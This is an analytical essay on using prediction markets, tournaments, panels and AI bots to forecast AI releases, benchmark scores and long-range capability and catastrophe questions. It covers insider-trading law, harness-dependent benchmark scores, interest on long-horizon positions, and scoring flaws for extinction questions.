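A court addressed part of the dispute on October 26, 2026, in the case of Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier. Prosecutors accuse him of using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled that commodities law covers insider trading on misappropriated information. But she left for trial whether these contracts were "swaps", the type of derivative at issue. Van Dyke has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection was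 due to begin in early December, according to Știrile ProTV's *Polymarket a alertat justiţia în cazul soldatului de elită*.

A swap must have some link to a "potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Van Dyke's lawyers argue that a military raid is not inherently economic. Prosecutors reply that investors in Venezuelan debt could have used the contracts as a hedge, as Steptoe's *Are Geopolitical Event Contracts "Swaps"?* (2026) explains. A model release probably fits the definition more easily than a raid or a list of celebrities, because a software company could use the contract to hedge against a rival's new product.

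The judge also accepted that the military's plans were property because they were valuable to it. A laboratory could surely make the same case for an unannounced launch date. Spagnuolo's argument about foreign betting would be little help to an engineer in San Francisco.

On June 10, 2026, the CFTC proposed a separate rule on which event contracts exchanges may list (Congressional Research Service, *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets*, 2026). The law firm Cahill notes that the rule will have legal effect only if the CFTC publishes a final version, which the agency doesn't have to do. Until then, the proposal doesn't change what a laboratory employee may trade.

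Polymarket's own rules now bar anyone who may hold confidential information about an event or could influence its outcome. Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and told ABC News that it had passed that number in the first three months of 2026 (*'Survival is at stake'*, 2026). It checks traders' names against public lists of election campaign staff, for example, but there is no equivalent official list of people who work on AI models or live with someone who does.

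### Do insiders make the price better?

Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to defend informed trading openly. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that he praised his site for creating a "financial incentive to divulge information to the market". A simple model shows why this argument is attractive and how informed trading can harm other people.

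Suppose a release contract starts at 50 cents, and 10 of every 100 traders know the answer. The other 90 are equally likely to buy or sell, and everyone trades one share. If the answer is yes, 55 people buy (the 10 insiders and 45 others). If the answer is no, only the 45 others buy. A market maker who sees someone buying should therefore put the chance of "yes" at 55%, and must charge 55 cents to break even. By the same reasoning, the market maker can pay a seller only 45 cents. The ordinary traders lose this 10-cent spread to the insiders.

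If the market maker keeps updating the price in this way, insiders also bring it closer to the truth:

| Share of traders who know the answer | Opening spread | Average number of trades before the price reaches 95 cents, if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 cents | 3,700 |
| 10% | 10 cents | 150 |
| 30% | 30 cents | 17 |

The model assumes that ordinary traders keep trading however much it costs them. If the 10-cent spread drives half of them away, insiders make up 18% of the remaining traders and the spread has to widen to 18 cents, which drives more ordinary traders away. Semafor reports that Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, is interested in prediction markets but won't take part if it thinks it will be trading against insiders. Sponsored rewards can keep some market makers in place, but part of the sponsor's money then goes to insiders.

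Insiders in the model also buy one share at a time and do not try to hide their trades. A real insider makes more money if the price stays wrong while he buys. Van Dyke allegedly spent about $30,000 on 13 bets and made a profit of $409,881. If he held all his shares to the end, he paid an average of roughly 7 cents for shares that paid out a dollar. He bought them over about a week, and for most of that time anyone reading the price would still have thought the event very unlikely. Insiders evidently do not always make a price accurate in time for the public to benefit.

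Even when insider information makes a market on a model release more accurate, the public benefit may be small. Schwarz distinguishes producing new information from making private information public, and suspects that on most short-term questions the right insiders know decisively more than anyone else. If leaks move a release contract from 50 to 95 cents two days before the launch, the public learns two days early what the company was about to announce. A customer about to sign with a competitor might benefit, but few other people would act differently.

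The employer loses control of its announcement, and rivals can infer the release date from the contract's price. Some staff can also change the outcome they are betting on. An engineer who has bet against a June release has a reason to delay it, for example by looking for more bugs in May, and with enough money at stake, such bets could affect the launch.

A laboratory that wants to draw on its employees' knowledge can run an internal market, as Google does. Employees who trade in it are not misappropriating information, because their employer has agreed to the trading. The public would see the forecasts only if the laboratory published them, which it has little reason to do for a secret launch. It might agree to publish forecasts on less sensitive matters, such as whether a safety evaluation will be finished on time.

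The ban on insiders is reasonable, but it weakens the case for using real money on questions about release dates. The remaining benefit is that money rewards outsiders' research, which is probably worth more three months before a launch than three days before it.

### One model with two scores

The outcome of a benchmark question can depend on a detail that nobody thought to put in the rules, even though these questions look more objective than release questions. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

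A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The foundation uses its Standard harness, which is neutral between developers, for like-for-like comparisons. Its Provider Adapter harness lets the model use features that OpenAI designed for managing context, the information available to the model as it works. The foundation reported both scores on the same day, so the difference between them doesn't reflect progress over time.

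Suppose an exchange had listed a contract on whether an AI system would score at least 80% by the end of that month:

| What the rules require | Outcome, based on Astra's scores |
|---|---|
| At least 80% on ARC-AGI-3 | Unclear, because the judge must choose a harness |
| At least 80% on the Standard harness | No |
| At least 80% on any harness in results from the ARC Prize Foundation | Yes |

Naming the foundation as the official source would not have helped, since it published both numbers.

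Traders have to forecast the judge's decision as well as the model's ability. Imagine that before the results they see a 20% chance that some model will pass on the Standard harness, and a 50% chance that one will pass only on the other harness. If they also think the judge is 60% likely to accept the second kind of pass, the contract is worth:

0.20 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.50

More than half of that 50-cent price comes from uncertainty about how the judge will read the rules. Someone who mistook the price for the probability of a pass on the Standard harness would think a pass was two and a half times as likely as traders believed.

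Release dates have similar gaps. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a rollout that began with a limited set of organisations and would reach paying ChatGPT users over the following days. The rules of the GPT-6 contract exclude a closed beta, so the first day of that rollout might not have counted as a release. The difference hardly matters for a contract with a December deadline, but it could have decided one that expired that night.

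Every design needs clear rules, but unclear rules cause different problems in each. On a real-money exchange, traders on both sides have a financial reason to argue for their own reading, and the exchange has to pay somebody. A tournament organiser can leave a botched question out of the scores, though some effort will have been wasted. With a panel, the organiser can read the explanations to find out which harness each expert had in mind. For a new benchmark, it would be sensible to try the question on a small panel or a play-money site first, then list it for real money once people have found the gaps in the rules. The final rules should at least specify the version of the test, the harness, the publisher of the score and what happens if the benchmark's maintainers revise the problems.

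### Can AI do the forecasting?

If software can forecast releases and benchmark scores as well as people can, sponsors may not need to pay human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that AI has probably caught up with superforecasters, based on ForecastBench alone. But when Metaculus compared bots with its Pro Forecasters on live questions, the Pros were still ahead as of May 2026.

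The Metaculus contests set a team of the best bots against a team of Pros. The score is the Peer score with only two competitors, so a negative number means that the bots did worse:

| Quarter | Bots' average score against the Pros | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter, 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter, 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter, 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
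| Second quarter, 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |

If a bot gives the actual outcome of a yes/no question a 50% chance and the Pros give it 61%, the gap is 20 points. The bots in these contests are long out of date. In May 2026, the best individual model trailed the Pros by about 16 points when it ran with simple instructions. Extra software for searching the web and checking the answer had added 5 to 11 points to the best bots' scores in late 2025. If newer models gain as much, the remaining gap could be quite small. Metaculus extended the trend in a straight line and projected that simple bots would overtake the Pros in June 2027.

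ForecastBench asks only yes/no questions, and a computer generates half of them from data such as share prices and economic statistics. People write the Metaculus questions, some of which ask for a number or a choice among several options. A benchmark score that rises steadily with each new model is a bit like the data behind the computer-generated questions, while the answer to a question about a release date often depends on recent news and the exact wording of the question's rules. So AI forecasters may be ready for many benchmark questions before they are ready for questions about releases, though neither organisation's overall scores can confirm this.

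Some of the bolder claims of superhuman forecasting come from tests on questions that had already resolved. These tests can mislead because a model may have seen the answer in its training data or in a search result with the wrong date. Rankings can also make a bot look better than it is. In the Metaculus Cup of spring 2026, one bot came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, but most of them answered few questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, it was also 33rd, which is below the middle.

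The best bot builders in late 2025 spent about $1.40 per question to run their models, compared with roughly $10,000 in fees for each LEAP question. The $1.40 excludes the work of building the bot, but that can take under 40 hours, and the same bot can answer thousands of questions.

Because bots cost so little to run, small subsidies could be enough to attract them. In the earlier example, Hanson's market maker offered $7 for correcting a price from 75% to 80%. That is too little for a human expert, but it would pay for five runs of a good bot. The bot's owner would have to tie up $223 to make the trade, but an expected return of 3% is attractive if the question resolves in a month or two. Sponsors might therefore get more from thin AI markets than the earlier calculations suggest, if the platform lets bots trade.

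Using bots to forecast still wouldn't remove human incentives. The bot's owner keeps the profit, and people who build bots for tournaments compete for prize money. Bots also depend on information that other people gather, such as journalists' reports, and they can copy human forecasts if those are public. If nobody earned anything by visiting a data-centre site or questioning a supplier, bots would have less information to use. For ordinary near-term questions, it probably makes sense to start with an AI forecast and save the money for people who can show that it is wrong.

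### Running the same questions everywhere

Schwarz wanted to compare real-money markets with Manifold and Metaculus, but too few of their questions overlapped. An organiser could avoid this problem by writing one set of AI questions and putting them to a real-money market, a play-money market, a reputation tournament, a paid panel and several AI forecasters. All would use the same rules and judge. The organiser would record every forecast at the same times, perhaps 90, 30 and 7 days before the deadline, and give each design a similar budget.

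Tournament entrants and panellists could copy the market price, which would be a serious problem. The organiser could keep a random third of the questions off the markets. If the panel did noticeably worse on those, it had probably been copying market prices on the rest.

The test would also have to be large. The earlier comparison of play money and real money on 208 football games had a standard error of 0.016. A study of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap is about 2.8 standard errors, or 4.5 percentage points. Detecting a two-point gap would take about 1,050 questions. AI questions would probably require more, since one big launch can settle dozens of them at once. Collecting enough questions would take a few years, unless the organiser looked only for large differences.

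The organiser should report releases and benchmarks separately, and check how far in advance each design did well. If the real-money market beat the others only on release dates, and only in the last few days, leaks would be the most likely explanation. If it was ahead 90 days out on benchmark scores for models that no laboratory had finished training, that would be much better evidence that money pays for research. But if AI forecasters matched the market that far ahead for a few dollars a question, it would be hard to justify a large subsidy for human traders.

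## Which design suits capability timelines several years out

A trader who bets correctly on a five-year question can still earn less than she would have from a savings account. On a question such as when AI will do a software engineer's job unaided, this opportunity cost can stop well-informed people from trading. Economists disagree about how much this distorts prices. If the distortion is small, or if exchanges can remove it by paying interest, real-money markets may work for capability timelines. Otherwise, organisers have to rely on panels and reputation scoring, or pay forecasters based on something that resolves sooner.

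### The return a trader needs

Suppose a contract pays $1 in *T* years if an event happens. A trader believes the chance is *q*, the price is *p*, and her money could earn a yearly return of *r* elsewhere. A "yes" share brings her an expected *q* dollars at resolution, while the same money in the bank would grow to *p* × (1 + *r*)^*T*. So she buys "yes" only if:

*q* ÷ *p* > (1 + *r*)^*T*

A "no" share costs 1 − *p* and pays $1 with probability 1 − *q*, so she buys "no" only if:

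(1 − *q*) ÷ (1 − *p*) > (1 + *r*)^*T*

At 4% interest, money in the bank grows by about 22% over five years, so either bet must offer an expected gain of at least that much. A forecaster who believes the chance is 5% will buy "yes" only below 4.1 cents and "no" only when "yes" costs more than 21.9 cents. Between those prices, she does nothing. Even when "yes" costs 20 cents, four times her own estimate, she won't buy "no" at 80 cents, because it would return an expected 95 cents after five years, while the same 80 cents in the bank would grow to 97.

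The no-trade range widens with the wait. At 4% interest:

| Trader's belief | One year | Five years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8 to 8.7 cents | 4.1 to 21.9 cents | 3.4 to 35.8 cents |
| 50% | 48.1 to 51.9 cents | 41.1 to 58.9 cents | 33.8 to 66.2 cents |
| 95% | 91.3 to 95.2 cents | 78.1 to 95.9 cents | 64.2 to 96.6 cents |

For the 5% trader, the five-year range extends less than a cent below her belief but 17 cents above it. *Long-Term Prediction Markets* (Antweiler, 2012) attributes this asymmetry to the different amounts of money at risk. When a contract costs 20 cents, someone who thinks the probability is 22% stakes 20 cents for an expected gain of 2 cents, a return of 10%. Someone who thinks it is 18% has to stake 80 cents for the same expected gain, a return of 2.5%. As the wait gets longer, the second trader stops trading first. Optimists therefore outnumber sceptics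 in cheap contracts and push the price up towards 50%. In expensive contracts the sceptics have the cheaper bet, so the price falls towards 50%.

Long contracts on dramatic, unlikely AI developments are therefore likely to be overpriced. At 4% annual interest over five years, even someone *certain* that an event won't happen has no reason to buy "no" until "yes" costs 17.8 cents. Below that price, people who already own "yes" shares can still sell them, but nobody new will buy "no".

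The trader can sell before the five years are up if other traders come to agree with her. But they also have to weigh the profit against the wait, so they may not move the price until the deadline is close.

Subsidies don't solve this. In the earlier example of Hanson's market maker, a trader who believed 80% bought "yes" shares until they cost 80 cents. If she had to wait five years for the payout, she would stop at 66 cents, because above that price she would earn more by keeping her money in the bank. A sponsor who doubled the subsidy would let her buy twice as many shares, but she would still stop at 66 cents.

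### Five years of trading on Intrade

The best-known evidence comes from Intrade, a real-money exchange. Page and Clemen (2013), in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?*, compared prices with how often events happened, using 512,612 transactions in 1,787 markets that opened between 2002 and 2007 and lasted about a month or more. Events priced at 20 cents happened 15.3% of the time, and those priced at 80 cents happened 87.4% of the time. This bias toward 50 cents was stronger when more than 100 days remained, as the theory predicts.

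Opportunity cost is unlikely to explain the whole bias. Someone who paid 80 cents for "no" on one of those 20-cent contracts could expect about 85 cents back, a gain of 6%. That is more than any bank paid over 205 days, the average length of the markets. Also, political events priced at 20 cents happened only 10.9% of the time, while prices for other events were only slightly off. Tying up a dollar costs the same in an election market as in a football market, so something else must have distorted the political prices. Page and Clemen suggest that some traders wanted to manipulate them. Supporters who bet on their own candidate would have a similar effect.

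Traders also bought and sold at prices near 0 and 100, where the simple model predicts no trade, and those prices were fairly accurate. Page and Clemen admit that the model can't explain this.

They then tested whether anyone could have profited from the bias. Buying everything above 50 cents and selling everything below it earned an average of 9.55% per trade in the second half of the data, before accounting for the wait. A trader who discounted future money at 25% a year would have gained nothing. That is a high rate for an investor, but perhaps not for someone who likes to gamble, because a one-year contract ties up money they could have put into many quick bets. Successful traders also miss other opportunities while they wait. Page and Clemen calculate that five trades in a row, each with an expected return of just 2%, would earn more than 10%.

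Intrade paid bank interest on balances above $20,000, but the bias persisted. This is some evidence against interest as a remedy, although most customers presumably held less and earned no interest.

Page and Clemen conclude that markets on events a year or more away will produce either no price or a biased one. Their longest market ran for 649 days, so for a question about AI in 2035 that conclusion rests more on their model than on their data. Little data exists for forecasts that far ahead. The Long Now Foundation's site Long Bets takes real-money bets on technology and other subjects, often over long periods. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, compared its bets with what the stakes could have earned in the stock market and judged the site dysfunctional as a prediction market.

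### A market of ten chatbots

On a real exchange, a distant question usually involves both a longer wait and worse information, so it is hard to tell which one makes the price less accurate. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, separated the two by simulating markets in which every trader was a copy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

Each market had ten traders with $10,000 apiece. Their instructions gave five of them a high tolerance for risk and five a medium one. The traders didn't know the true probability of the event, which was either 5% or 95%, but each saw the results of 200 private random draws at that probability. They traded for ten rounds, then put their remaining cash into a safe asset or a stock-like one. Maresca varied whether the event resolved in four days or two years and whether positions earned interest at the safe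 rate of 4% a year, and ran each of the four combinations 100 times.

| | Four days, no interest | Two years, no interest | Four days, interest | Two years, interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error of the final price, in percentage points | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Share of traders' wealth in the market at the end | 74.9% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 61.6% |
| Final gap between best offers to buy and sell | 1.3 cents | 2.7 cents | 1.1 cents | 2.3 cents |

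Without interest, the longer wait raised the average error by 0.72 percentage points. Maresca calls this a pricing bias, though it measures the size of the errors and not their direction. An extended version of Antweiler's model predicts a much larger effect, roughly 6 points, under the same conditions. Paying interest removed 0.60 of the 0.72 points, or about 83%.

The 83% reduction is uncertain, since its p-value of 0.022 suggests the true reduction could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.1 points. When Maresca averaged the errors over all ten rounds, the effect of paying interest was no longer statistically significant. The effect on participation is much clearer. Traders put more than three times as much of their wealth into the two-year market when it paid interest, and that much more money should at least make the market harder to manipulate.

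The small error is compatible with the no-trade range. Traders who believe an outcome has a 5% chance and face a two-year wait would not correct a price between 4.6 and 12.2 cents. But someone has to push the price up first, and none of the ten traders in these markets favoured an outcome. They all had good information and were told to maximise their wealth. A market on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, has many people who favour an outcome.

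Maresca also left out traders with a low tolerance for risk, because they rarely traded in pilot runs. Real markets include such people, so the participation figures are probably too high. No news arrived during the simulated two years, so nobody had to decide whether to hold a losing position. The simulation is good evidence that waiting alone needn't make a price inaccurate when traders are sensible and well informed, but it is weak evidence about how humans would trade a five-year contract on AI.

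### Which AI contracts earn interest

Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, at 4.05%. By November 2026 the rate was 3.5%, according to Kalshi's help page. The page doesn't exclude any event contracts by name, so AI contracts should qualify. Customers must be in the United States and keep an average of at least $250 in the account, so someone with only $100 on an AGI contract gets no interest.

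Polymarket chooses which contracts earn interest. In March 2026 it was paying 4% on 13 events, including the 2028 presidential election and a ceasefire in Ukraine, none of which were about AI. In late April, the contracts at the top of Struct's *Earn 4% Markets* were all about the 2028 election except one on a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Polymarket pays the interest out of its own treasury, which may explain why it sticks to popular subjects.

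How much the interest helps depends on what the trader would otherwise do with the money. The table takes the same 5% belief and five-year wait, and assumes that the price stays put and the trader reinvests the interest:

| What the trader could earn elsewhere | No-trade range without interest | No-trade range with Kalshi's 3.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, in savings | 4.1 to 21.9 cents | 4.9 to 7.5 cents |
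| 10%, in shares | 3.1 to 41.0 cents | 3.6 to 32.0 cents |

The problem nearly disappears for a saver but remains large for someone who would otherwise own shares. The comparison with shares is a little unfair, though, because they can lose value.

Interest on Kalshi positions should keep large errors out of the "before 2030" price in its AGI contract, but not errors of a few cents. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gave the contract's prices in April 2026 as 15 cents for "before 2027", 26 for "before 2028" and 44 for "before 2030". A sceptic who put the chance of OpenAI achieving AGI before 2030 at 30% could buy "no" for 56 cents and expect 70 back, a return of about 6% a year on top of the interest. Someone who put it at 40% would expect less than 2% a year on top, and might not bother.

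Very small probabilities stay too high for the same reason. On April 27, 2026, Polymarket traders gave Kim Kardashian a 0.8% chance of winning the 2028 Republican presidential nomination, in a contract that paid the 4% interest. Anyone who bet against her could expect to make at most 0.3% a year on top of that interest.

An exchange could pay more than a bank. Kalshi offers 7% on some perpetual futures, which are open-ended bets on prices such as Bitcoin's, until the payments reach $7 million. It could make a similar offer for multi-year AI contracts. Antweiler proposes that the exchange invest traders' cash in a portfolio that suits their appetite for risk, so that they give up nothing by betting.

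Antweiler's idea was meant for climate questions, and it has a drawback for AI. Suppose the exchange invests the stakes in a share fund, and a trader thinks the fund will be worth twice as much if AGI arrives. A winning "yes" would then pay out when the fund is worth more. If she believes the chance of AGI is 5%, she would buy "yes" at up to 9.5% of a fund unit, so removing the original bias this way would introduce a new one.

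### Paying out sooner

On a play-money site, the operator can remove opportunity cost by lending each user a small amount for each question, as Scott Alexander proposed for Manifold. Because users can spend each loan only on its own question, the no-trade range disappears. But the reward is tiny. A user who borrows 10 mana to buy "no" shares in a five-year contract at 85, when she thinks they are worth 95, expects to make 1.2 mana. That might be enough for her to place the bet, but not to spend an evening reading about AI. Loans therefore make a play-money market more like Metaculus, where users stake nothing to state an opinion.

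An exchange could also split a long contract into yearly ones. At the end of 2027, the first would pay the 2028 contract's price on that day, or $1 if the event had already happened. Each later contract would work the same way, until the last paid $1 or nothing. Traders would wait at most a year to be paid. A sceptic who puts the probability at 5%, and expects next year's traders to agree, would buy "no" whenever "yes" cost more than 8.7 cents, rather than the 21.9 cents needed with a single long contract.

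But next year's traders will be waiting for their money too. If the contract costs 8.7 cents next year, they will have no reason to correct the price. A sceptic who foresees this will buy "no" this year only if the contract costs more than 12.2 cents. Over five links, that limit rises to 21.9 cents, the same as for the single contract. Chaining helps only if traders expect something, such as news, to correct next year's price. It also pays people to guess what other traders will think, as reciprocal scoring does, and gives them a reason to manipulate the next contract's price on settlement day. The exchange could make that harder by settling on a month's average price.

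Organisers can avoid the wait altogether by asking about an early indicator. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will do a software engineer's job by 2032. She thinks that if it will, some model has a 60% chance of passing a certain demanding programming test in 2027, and if it won't, a 30% chance. Her forecast for the test is:

0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.39

If a model passes the test, she should raise her 2032 forecast to 46%, and if none does, she should cut it to 20%. Any design can reward her within a year or so for her 39% forecast that a model will pass, but nobody can score the 46% or the 20% before 2032. A second forecaster might also say 39% but think the test irrelevant and keep a 2032 forecast of 30% whatever the result. The two would get the same score on the test question, even though they disagree about what its result implies for 2032.

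Recent experience gives some reason to worry about the link between indicators and the outcomes they are meant to predict. Todd found that LEAP's forecasters mostly underestimated benchmark scores but were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Anyone who treated the benchmarks as an indicator of economic disruption would so far have been misled. So money spent on indicator questions buys good forecasts of the indicators, but a panel still has to debate what those indicators mean.

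### Trusting people who were right before

Another way to use short-run questions is to score forecasters on them and give the more accurate forecasters more weight on distant questions. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers a test of this approach. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall.

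On AI they were not equal. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the probability that each group had assigned to what eventually happened on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to postgraduate level) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all three benchmarks. This suggests giving the experts more weight on AI timelines, but how much more depends on how independent the three results are. If they were fully independent, multiplying each column would give the probability each group assigned to all three outcomes, and the experts' figure is 17 times the superforecasters'. Someone who began by trusting the groups equally would then give the experts 95% of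 the weight. But one misjudgement about language models would have thrown off all three forecasts. If the three together count as one typical question, the experts get 72%.

This record is weak evidence about who is right on long-run risk. The two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament, so readers who judged them on that basis would give their views roughly equal weight. Those who counted only the AI benchmarks would favour the experts, but they would have to assume that skill at predicting scores on a benchmark such as MATH carries over to predicting whether AI will be dangerous in 2070.

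People in a forecasting contest and experts talking with a colleague had different incentives from participants in the persuasion tournament, but they underestimated the same trend. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned the contest's forecasts on MATH and MMLU earlier, through Hypermind. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) recalls that after the first year the actual scores were far out in the upper tail of the forecasts, and that he and the experts he had talked to had also guessed too low.

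Accuracy weights can also penalize people for mistakes they no longer make. A formula based on Todd's early LEAP forecasts would reduce his weight for errors he says he has since corrected. It would make sense to give recent questions more weight, and to treat a batch of benchmark results from the same year as only slightly more informative than a single result.

### When the yardstick breaks first

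A multi-year contract needs a measurement that will still work at the end. METR's time horizon has no maximum in principle, but measuring it requires tasks long enough to challenge the models. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Anthropic's Mythos preview had already reached at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate.

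The stricter 80% version, which LEAP asked about, stood at 3.1 hours. If it doubled every four months, it would pass 16 hours in under ten months. So a contract on whether any model will reach 100 hours by 2030 could have a correct answer that no one can determine from METR's current tasks. METR may well build longer tasks, but traders would have to guess how the new results will compare with the old ones.

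That uncertainty adds to the cost of waiting. Suppose a five-year contract that pays $1 costs 50 cents, and a trader thinks it has a 70% chance of paying out. Her expected gain is 40%, above the 22% she needs. Now suppose there is an even chance that the measure used to settle the contract becomes unusable and the exchange refunds everyone without interest. Her expected payment falls to 60 cents and her expected gain to 20%, so she keeps her money in the bank.

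Questions about AGI avoid dependence on one test, but every organiser defines the term differently:

| Question | What counts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, AGI contract | OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI | 44% before 2030 (April 2026) |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | One system passes a set of tests, including a maths exam and a video game | Median of August 2028 (July 2026) |
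| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | One system passes a harder set, including assembling a model car | Median of October 2032 (July 2026) |
| LEAP | Most panellists agree that AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, if it happens before 2100 (spring 2026) |

These dates span more than twenty years, but not all of that gap reflects disagreement about AI, because the questions set different tests. A system could pass the exam and the video game but still be a poor lawyer, or outperform nearly all lawyers but be unable to pick up a toy wheel. LEAP's dates also assume that AGI arrives this century, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held both median views would reach a 50% overall chance of AGI only when the conditional chance reached 62.5%, some time after 2050.

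Kalshi's definition is the easiest to judge and probably the least useful. Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027* lists nearly the same contract on Polymarket, with 504 traders and $78,000 in trading by June 2026. Both contracts depend on what OpenAI chooses to announce. Its executives could have commercial or legal reasons to announce AGI early or never, and a rival's AGI wouldn't count. A trader can make money by studying OpenAI's incentives without learning anything about the technology.

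LEAP's vote doesn't depend on any benchmark lasting until 2040, because the panellists will judge whatever AI exists then. But they may have raised their standards by that time, as people tend to do when machines improve. A real-money exchange would have trouble paying out on such a vote, especially if panellists could trade on it. Vague resolution criteria do less harm on a panel or a reputation site, because readers want the yearly forecasts and the reasons for them long before anyone votes.

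The organisers could find out how much the definitions matter by putting the Metaculus questions to LEAP's panel. If the experts gave dates near 2032 for the harder Metaculus question, the gap would be mostly due to wording. If they still said 2050, it would be mostly due to disagreement about AI, or to differences in who answers the question.

### What would settle it

An exchange could test the effect of interest directly by paying it on a random selection of its new multi-year AI contracts. Waiting for outcomes would take years, and there may never be enough of them. If events priced at 20 cents happen 15.3% of the time, as they did on Intrade, a study would need about 460 independent contracts at that price to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI contracts are also not independent, since one breakthrough could decide many of them.

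Researchers could get an answer sooner by asking traders what they believe. Maresca's simulated traders stated a probability in every round. In the two-year market without interest, the final price was 2.3 points from their average belief, compared with 1.7 points when the market paid interest. An exchange could survey a few hundred people who follow its AI contracts, including those who decided not to trade, and compare their probabilities with the prices. If prices were several points closer to 50% than people's beliefs, and interest closed the gap, opportunity cost would be the main problem and exchanges could largely fix it. If the gap remained, enthusiasts and gamblers would be the more likely cause, and interest would mainly pay them to stay.

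Kalshi has now paid interest for two years, so the first two-year contracts to earn it throughout are coming due, and their outcomes will be worth checking. If prices two years out prove about as accurate as Maresca's simulation suggests, there would be a good case for using real money on AI questions of that length, at least where the measure used to resolve them is likely to remain in use. Schwarz's finding that busier long markets were more accurate also supports this, though his longer group included markets as short as 90 days. Neither result would be much evidence about forecasts for 2035. For dates that far off, it seems wiser to ask a panel and a reputation site the same questions every year, and to spend any prize money on indicators that resolve within about two years.

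LEAP can test whether past accuracy deserves extra weight. By 2028 it could check whether the members who did best on the 2026 questions also did best on the 2028 ones, counting each family of benchmarks once. It could then compare their AGI dates with everyone else's. If the same people did best both times and their dates were clearly earlier or later than the rest, that would be a reason to move the panel's median towards theirs. If the top members from 2026 did no better than average in 2028, the institute should go on counting every expert equally.

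## Why stakes and scores fail on catastrophe questions

A sceptic who bets against a five-year AI contract has to wait for her money, but she gets it if she is right. On catastrophe questions, a forecaster can be right and still get no useful payout. Nobody can collect after human extinction, and after a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, survivors' winnings may buy very little. If a government asks how much a licensing law lowered the risk, forecasts can't be checked even if no disaster happens, because nobody can observe the world without the law.

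### Why "yes" on extinction is worth nothing

Imagine a contract that pays $1 if AI causes human extinction by 2035. A "yes" share costs *p* dollars and a "no" share costs 1 − *p*. A trader has some savings that she plans to keep until 2035 anyway:

| What she does | If humanity survives | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps 1 − *p* in cash | Has 1 − *p* dollars | Worthless |
| Buys "no" for 1 − *p* | Has $1 | Worthless |
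| Buys "yes" for *p* | Has nothing | Worthless |

If she believes the chance of extinction is *q*, the cash is worth (1 − *q*) × (1 − *p*) to her and the "no" share is worth (1 − *q*) × 1. The (1 − *q*) cancels out, so she prefers "no" to cash whenever it costs less than a dollar, whether she puts the risk at 1% or 90%. A "yes" share can only lose money, so everyone wants to sell it and its price falls to zero whatever traders believe.

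*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* suggests that this is a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi don't list such a contract. Opportunity cost might keep the price slightly above zero, but that small price would reflect interest rates, not the danger. A speculator could also buy "yes" at 2 cents, hoping to sell at 5 after some alarming news. But whoever pays 5 cents will need another buyer, and the last buyer is left with a worthless share.

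A larger subsidy strengthens the incentive to understate the risk. Suppose a trader using Hanson's market maker, with *b* (which scales the subsidy) set at $1,000, raises the estimate from 1% to 10% because she believes the risk is 10%. If humanity survives, she loses $95. If it doesn't, the program owes her $2,303, which she can't spend. With ten times the subsidy, she would lose $953 if humanity survives. Someone who instead pushed an estimate of 10% down to 0.1% would make $104 on survival with the smaller subsidy and $1,044 with the larger one, so the sponsor would be paying people to say that the risk is negligible.

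### Points and reputations

Metaculus forecasters earn points and don't stake money. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?*, posted by the Metaculus user jzima (2017), has drawn about 1,800 forecasters, who together put the chance at 1%. Under the Baseline formula, a forecaster who says 10% gets about 85 points if humanity survives, while one who says 0.1% gets almost 100. Nobody will ever lose points for saying 0.1%, because no one would be left to score the question if humanity went extinct. Peer scores don't help, because they depend on the same outcome.

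Metaculus has warned its forecasters about this problem. A reader of Astral Codex Ten quoted its note on a similar question, whether Metaculus would still exist in 2030. According to the note, forecasting 99% was the best way to collect points whatever the real probability, because a defunct site can't deduct any, but players should still "predict in good faith". Elsewhere on Astral Codex Ten, a commenter writing on Metaculus' behalf said that where extinction biases the incentives, "we encourage forecasters to predict their true beliefs". The scoring rule doesn't enforce either request.

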